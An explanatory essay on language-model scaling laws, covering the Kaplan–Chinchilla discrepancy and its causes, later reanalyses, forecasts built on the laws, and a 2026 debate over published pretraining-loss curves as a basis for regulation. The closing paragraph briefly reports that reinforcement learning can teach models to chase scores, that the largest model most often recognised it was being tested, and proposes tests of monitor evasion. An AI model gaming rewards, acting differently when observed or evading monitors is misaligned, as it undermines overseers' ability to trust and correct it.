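A model's last layer turns its internal vector into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI had left this layer out of its compute count, along with the embeddings. The layer accounted for about 10% of the compute in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. OpenAI also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.6 billion tokens, a warmup longer than the entire best run for some small models. Those models had to train on extra text just to finish the warmup. This made the smallest compute budgets seem to need more data, so the need appeared to grow only slowly as budgets rose.

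The fourth row counts against DeepMind's explanation. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup reached 0.50 with no decay. Decay lowers the loss, and the benefit increases with scale, so DeepMind was right that the schedule matters for a model's quality, but it has little effect on the best model size.

The first row reproduces the exponent of 0.88 that OpenAI found before correcting for batch size, but the published recommendation used 0.73. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but undid the fixes to the last layer and the warmup, they got 0.72, so those two problems are enough to explain the published gap. Pearce and Song attributed most of the gap to miscounting alone. However, their simulation assumed that small models were otherwise well trained, and their real runs used about a thousandth of the compute,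 so the retraining at OpenAI's scale is better evidence. Both groups agree that the miscounting was a major cause and the decay schedule was not.

This research reached a wider public in July 2026, when Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimising language models at OpenAI, described the problem as a "bug" in the 2020 paper. According to the blog post *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), Almeida admitted that he had missed it too and asked for a corrective note on the paper. An article that spread on Chinese social media then claimed that the bug had wasted a trillion dollars of compute. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* rejects that claim and argues that any team working under the conditions of 2020 would have got the same biased curve.

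"Bug" is a fair word for the warmup and the missing last layer, which were specific, fixable errors that pushed the result in a known direction. There is no sign that anyone meant to mislead. But the blog post's defence is too generous. Porian and colleagues note that one of the 2020 paper's plots shows the best runs at many budgets ending before or soon after the 3,000 steps of warmup. Kaplan and colleagues had also warned that they had not tried higher learning rates on short runs. A careful reader could have spotted the problem in 2020, though apparently nobody did.

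### Checks on the Chinchilla result

DeepMind's paper had an error of its own. Its third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the other two methods and Chinchilla itself pointed to 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, recovered the size, compute and loss of 245 training runs from the position and colour of the dots in one of the paper's figures. They set aside five outliers and refitted the formula to the rest:

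L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

This gives an exponent of 0.51 and a ratio of about 20. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the discrepancy arose because their fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. The same fault had produced a confidence interval for the exponent of 0.454 to 0.455, which is so narrow that it would have required some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) used a different extraction method on the same figure and also found an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval over forty times wider than DeepMind's.

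The corrected formula can also be used to estimate the effect of the 2020 mistake. For GPT-3's compute budget, it predicts a loss of 1.99 nats if the budget is split between model size and data by the Chinchilla rule, 2.01 with GPT-3's actual split and 2.03 with the 2020 formula's. The 0.02-nat difference between the first two is no larger than the variation Kaplan and colleagues saw between runs with different random starting values, which helps explain why nobody noticed the problem from GPT-3's loss alone. By this formula, though, GPT-3 used about 1.6 times as much compute as a model following the Chinchilla rule would have needed for the same loss, and the 2020 split would have used nearly three times as much. The estimate is approximate because it extrapolates from models of at most 16 billion parameters trained on DeepMind's text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025)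 derives this kind of multiplier for any budget and finds that from about 10^23 operations it follows a power law in compute.

Reanalysis of this kind can expose a bad fit, but any flaw in the original training runs carries over into the recovered data. New runs can identify causes, as Porian and colleagues showed, but only at scales that outsiders can afford. Their largest run used about one petaflop-day, several thousand times less compute than Chinchilla. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, their fit came within 15% of its model size. That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a bend in the trend at larger budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues saw slight curvature in their own data, which suggested that even their rule might make the largest models too big.

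The finding that parameters and data should grow at nearly equal rates has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) deliberately distorted DeepMind's parameter counts in four ways and found that the main results survived sizable errors. Additive or systematic errors affected the results most, because they could make the best ratio of tokens to parameters change with scale. Leaving out the embedding tables is an error of this type.

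The details are less certain. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites work from the same year by Czech, Xu and colleagues on systematic biases in DeepMind's second method. That method fits a parabola, which is symmetric, but when α and β differ, the loss rises more steeply on one side of the best model size. The third method's formula becomes less accurate when data is very scarce and when a model trains far beyond the recommended ratio, according to the research digest *The week of Aug 10* (2026). Videau and colleagues addressed this by letting the benefit of extra text depend on model size.

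The best number of training tokens per parameter is not always 20. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, found an exponent of 0.58 on an open imitation of OpenAI's web text. That exponent favours larger models, and DeepSeek credited the quality of the data. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection and suspected that DeepSeek had trained on it more than once. DeepMind's scaling runs all used less than one full pass through their data, so its rule assumes a supply of fresh text. If that supply runs out, D stops growing, and extra compute can reduce only the A/N^α term in the formula. Larger models then become the better use of compute again, though this could change once researchers know how much a second or third pass through the same text is worth.

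## How laboratories and forecasters used the laws

OpenAI decided to spend heavily on compute before it had any scaling laws to publish. In March 2019, when it set up a company that could take investors' money, it announced that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, six months before the paper appeared. The paper did affect how OpenAI spent the money.

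Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) makes the most direct claim of the laws' influence. It says that members of the company's founding team worked out the laws in 2019 and then, "justified in part by these results", led the effort to train GPT-3. The founders have an interest in taking the credit, but the 2020 GPT-3 paper supports their account. It gives the scaling analysis as the reason for training such a large model on so little text.

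Later statements are weaker evidence that the 2020 paper influenced spending. In the essay *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a company can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" on AI and get continuous, predictable gains, and he credited scaling laws with predicting this. Weeks earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in late 2024, Dario Amodei said he expected the cost of a frontier model to rise from about $1 billion to more than $10 billion in 2026. Both men cited scaling to justify spending, but by then they could also point to paying customers and several generations of better models, so their statements don't show that they would have spent less without the paper.

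### The large models of 2021

Three of the largest language models announced in the year and a half after GPT-3 later seemed to have far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. The last two columns below show the results of applying the 2020 formula and the Chinchilla rule to each model's compute.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Parameters by the 2020 formula | Parameters by the Chinchilla rule |
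|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 320 billion | 52 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 440 billion | 65 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 650 billion | 85 billion |

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed both the 2020 paper and GPT-3's example for this pattern. The paper's advice seems to have reached the three developers mostly through GPT-3. A developer who applied the 2020 formula to its own compute budget would have built a still larger model and trained it on 150 to 200 billion tokens. Instead, all three used about as much text as GPT-3, although their compute budgets differed by a factor of nearly three. Microsoft and Nvidia had the further motive of demonstrating their software for training across thousands of chips.

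### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the use that Kaplan and colleagues had in mind, which was to forecast an expensive run from cheap ones. OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, none of them with more than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted

L = a × C^b + c

where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss that the 2020 formulas lacked. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at its early results, the team predicted the final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training. The prediction was very close. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise, because OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its compute, but a forecast made in advance is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

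The team also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The approach failed for other abilities. On a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### From scaling relations to dates

Ajeya Cotra, who had commented on a draft of the 2020 paper, used scaling relations for a much longer forecast. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The central part of the calculation runs as follows:

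1. Estimate the model's size. Cotra put the human brain at about 10^15 operations a second, guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many, and derived a number of parameters from that.
2. Estimate the number of training examples. Cotra had this grow as roughly the 0.8 power of the parameters, close to the 0.74 in Kaplan and colleagues' overfitting rule. Ten times the parameters then needs 6.3 times the examples. Each example also costs ten times as much to process, so compute rises 63-fold.
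3. Decide how long an example lasts. A model that predicts words gets feedback at once, but one that learns to run a company might wait years to find out whether a decision was good. Cotra considered lengths from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years.
4. Combine the results with other estimates, such as the computation a brain performs while growing up, or that of all animal brains over evolution. Weighting them gives a probability for each amount of compute that training might take with 2020 methods.
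5. Convert compute into dates. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half, and that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling. The probability for a given year is the chance that such a budget would be enough.

The median date was around 2050. Two years later Cotra moved it to about 2040.

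This result depended less on the scaling relation than on the assumed length of each training example. Under the assumptions in the last step, the amount of training a leading developer could afford doubles about 1.3 times a year until spending reaches its ceiling. The Chinchilla finding, that data should grow in proportion to parameters, would quadruple the data for a model a thousand times larger than the size at which the two rules agree, delaying the date by about a year and a half. Making each example a thousand times longer would delay it by almost eight years, and no scaling experiment had measured how long the examples must be.

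The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that simple neural networks become ever more intelligent when trained at sufficient scale on varied data. Branwen had expected the scaling curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters. When they did not bend even after GPT-3 passed that size, Branwen inferred that models with trillions of parameters would be both useful and affordable. Branwen also predicted that few organisations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race, which turned out to be badly wrong. Branwen admitted that the curves could not show which abilities would appear at which loss.

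Epoch AI has used the laws more narrowly. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), its researchers asked whether electricity, chips, data or communication delays would stop the compute used in the largest training runs from growing about fourfold a year. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. By the Chinchilla rule, such a run would train a model with about 40 trillion parameters on 800 trillion tokens. The forecast covers what developers could build, but not how capable the resulting model would be.

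### Is the improvement worth the cost?

In *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord complains that each further gain takes vastly more compute. He extends this complaint to models that reason at length before answering. He argues that their test scores seem to rise steadily only because the published charts put compute on a logarithmic axis.

Defenders of scaling can reply that a small fall in loss may bring a large gain in capability. GPT-4 used roughly 60 times GPT-3's compute. Under the 2020 compute law, that increase lowers the loss by only 19%, yet users found GPT-4 far more capable. Compute has also grown fast enough so far to supply the large increases the laws require, and growth of fourfold a year amounts to a millionfold in ten years. But much of that growth has come from larger budgets, and no company can multiply its spending indefinitely. Ord's objection is therefore stronger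 as a warning about the long run than as an account of the years since 2020.

The reply also assumes that lower loss reliably brings more ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. Suppose an answer counts only if all ten of its tokens are right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%, one at 80% scores 11%, and one at 95% scores 60%. Accuracy per token improves gradually, but the useful ability still arrives abruptly. To predict it from a loss curve, a forecaster must also know how success on the task depends on the token probabilities.

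### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning, a second stage of training, has since weakened the link further. The model attempts tasks, and the training program makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Laboratories have used this method to teach models to write out long chains of reasoning. It need not improve a model's prediction of ordinary text, which is what the 2020 laws describe.

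Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years of its data as in the two before. The acceleration began in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch cautions that it can't separate the effects of several changes by their timing, because they came within a few months of each other. One of these changes was the use of more compute for each answer. Epoch found no acceleration on one set of coding tasks, where models had only five attempts and no outside tools.

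In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reports that OpenAI's models sped up by a factor of about two in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The data are sparse, but this would fit the two companies adopting large-scale reinforcement learning at different times.

People still disagree about how much of the gain depends on spending more and more on each answer. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues for the claim in its title. A reader proposed testing this by checking whether the cost of completing tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete.

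### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that progress in training better predictors is the key to understanding advances in AI, and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. A loss of 0.76 nats gives a perplexity of 2.1, which means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens.

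OpenAI measured its models' loss on held-out code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Little evidence supports this forecast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's retort that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

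Cotra, by then at the evaluation group METR, analysed the curve with Denain two days later. Their *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fits two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

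The standard scaling laws would suggest that the loss falls more slowly over time. If compute grows by the same factor every year, a power law reduces the loss by the same percentage every year, so each reduction is smaller than the last in absolute terms. The reductions shrink even faster if the loss has an irreducible minimum.

The acceleration is consistent with those laws, because they describe what happens when a laboratory changes scale but keeps its methods. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, every point on the curve of loss against compute moves left by a factor of two, and the slope stays the same. A laboratory that finds several such methods in one year can see its loss fall sharply while each method still follows a power law.

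Some methods also change the slope. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network design that has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by 4 in a run of 10^25. If that advantage grew steadily, it would raise a compute exponent of 0.050 to about 0.056.

OpenAI plotted loss against date, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from better methods and how much from more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the 2020 exponent of 0.050 also holds for OpenAI's code, which is uncertain, the slow period corresponds to compute, or its equivalent in better methods, growing by a factor of roughly 1.6 a year, and the fast period to a factor of about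 40. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest released model on the chart, the average is a factor of between three and four a year. That is no faster than the growth in compute alone that Epoch had measured by 2024.

This favours a less dramatic reading of the break, in which OpenAI stalled and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the research accumulated over that time all at once in about March 2026. Measurement may also have distorted the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each new token held more text, the loss per token would rise even if the model predicted just as well, hiding some progress in 2024. Ord suspected that the curve's shape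 was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of code was small.

The two capability indexes that METR examined show no matching break in early 2026. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in the loss, so the two measures need not start improving faster at the same time.

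### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses on December 4. He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but argued that it is inadequate by itself as the basis for a limit on AI development. His main evidence was a comparison with Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the values:

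| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies used different text and units, so only losses from the same company are comparable. A loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Loss is still informative when models receive similar later training. For example, GPT-4.5 scored ten points above GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but not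 an upper bound.

Anthropic's curve accelerates less than OpenAI's. The loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. That is a fall of about 0.020 per year before April 2026 and 0.022 per year after it. The best of Anthropic's unreleased models had reached 0.225 by November, which makes the decline since April clearly faster, at about 0.04 per year.

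Sam McCandlish disclosed on the same day that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train. If the largest runs had kept growing fourfold a year since GPT-4's release, they would have reached about 3 × 10^27 by then. Anthropic's figures don't contradict Epoch's trend, which covers only the largest runs anywhere. But they show that a company can stay at the frontier with far less compute, which Kaplan attributed to rapid algorithmic progress.

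The disclosure also matters for regulation. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing rules on the assumption that more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心.

Developers could also get around a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would have a very high loss on ordinary text. Kaplan noted that subtler changes, such as a different learning-rate schedule at the end of pretraining, could also raise the loss without harming the finished product. Raising the loss this way would cost a company almost nothing, because customers don't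 pay for low loss.

Kaplan still worried that a cap would push laboratories towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour was lower in its largest current model (2.67) than in its smallest (3.19). But the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so the result is tentative. Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of ability once all training is finished, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also suggested limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two differed mainly over how much to rely on loss.
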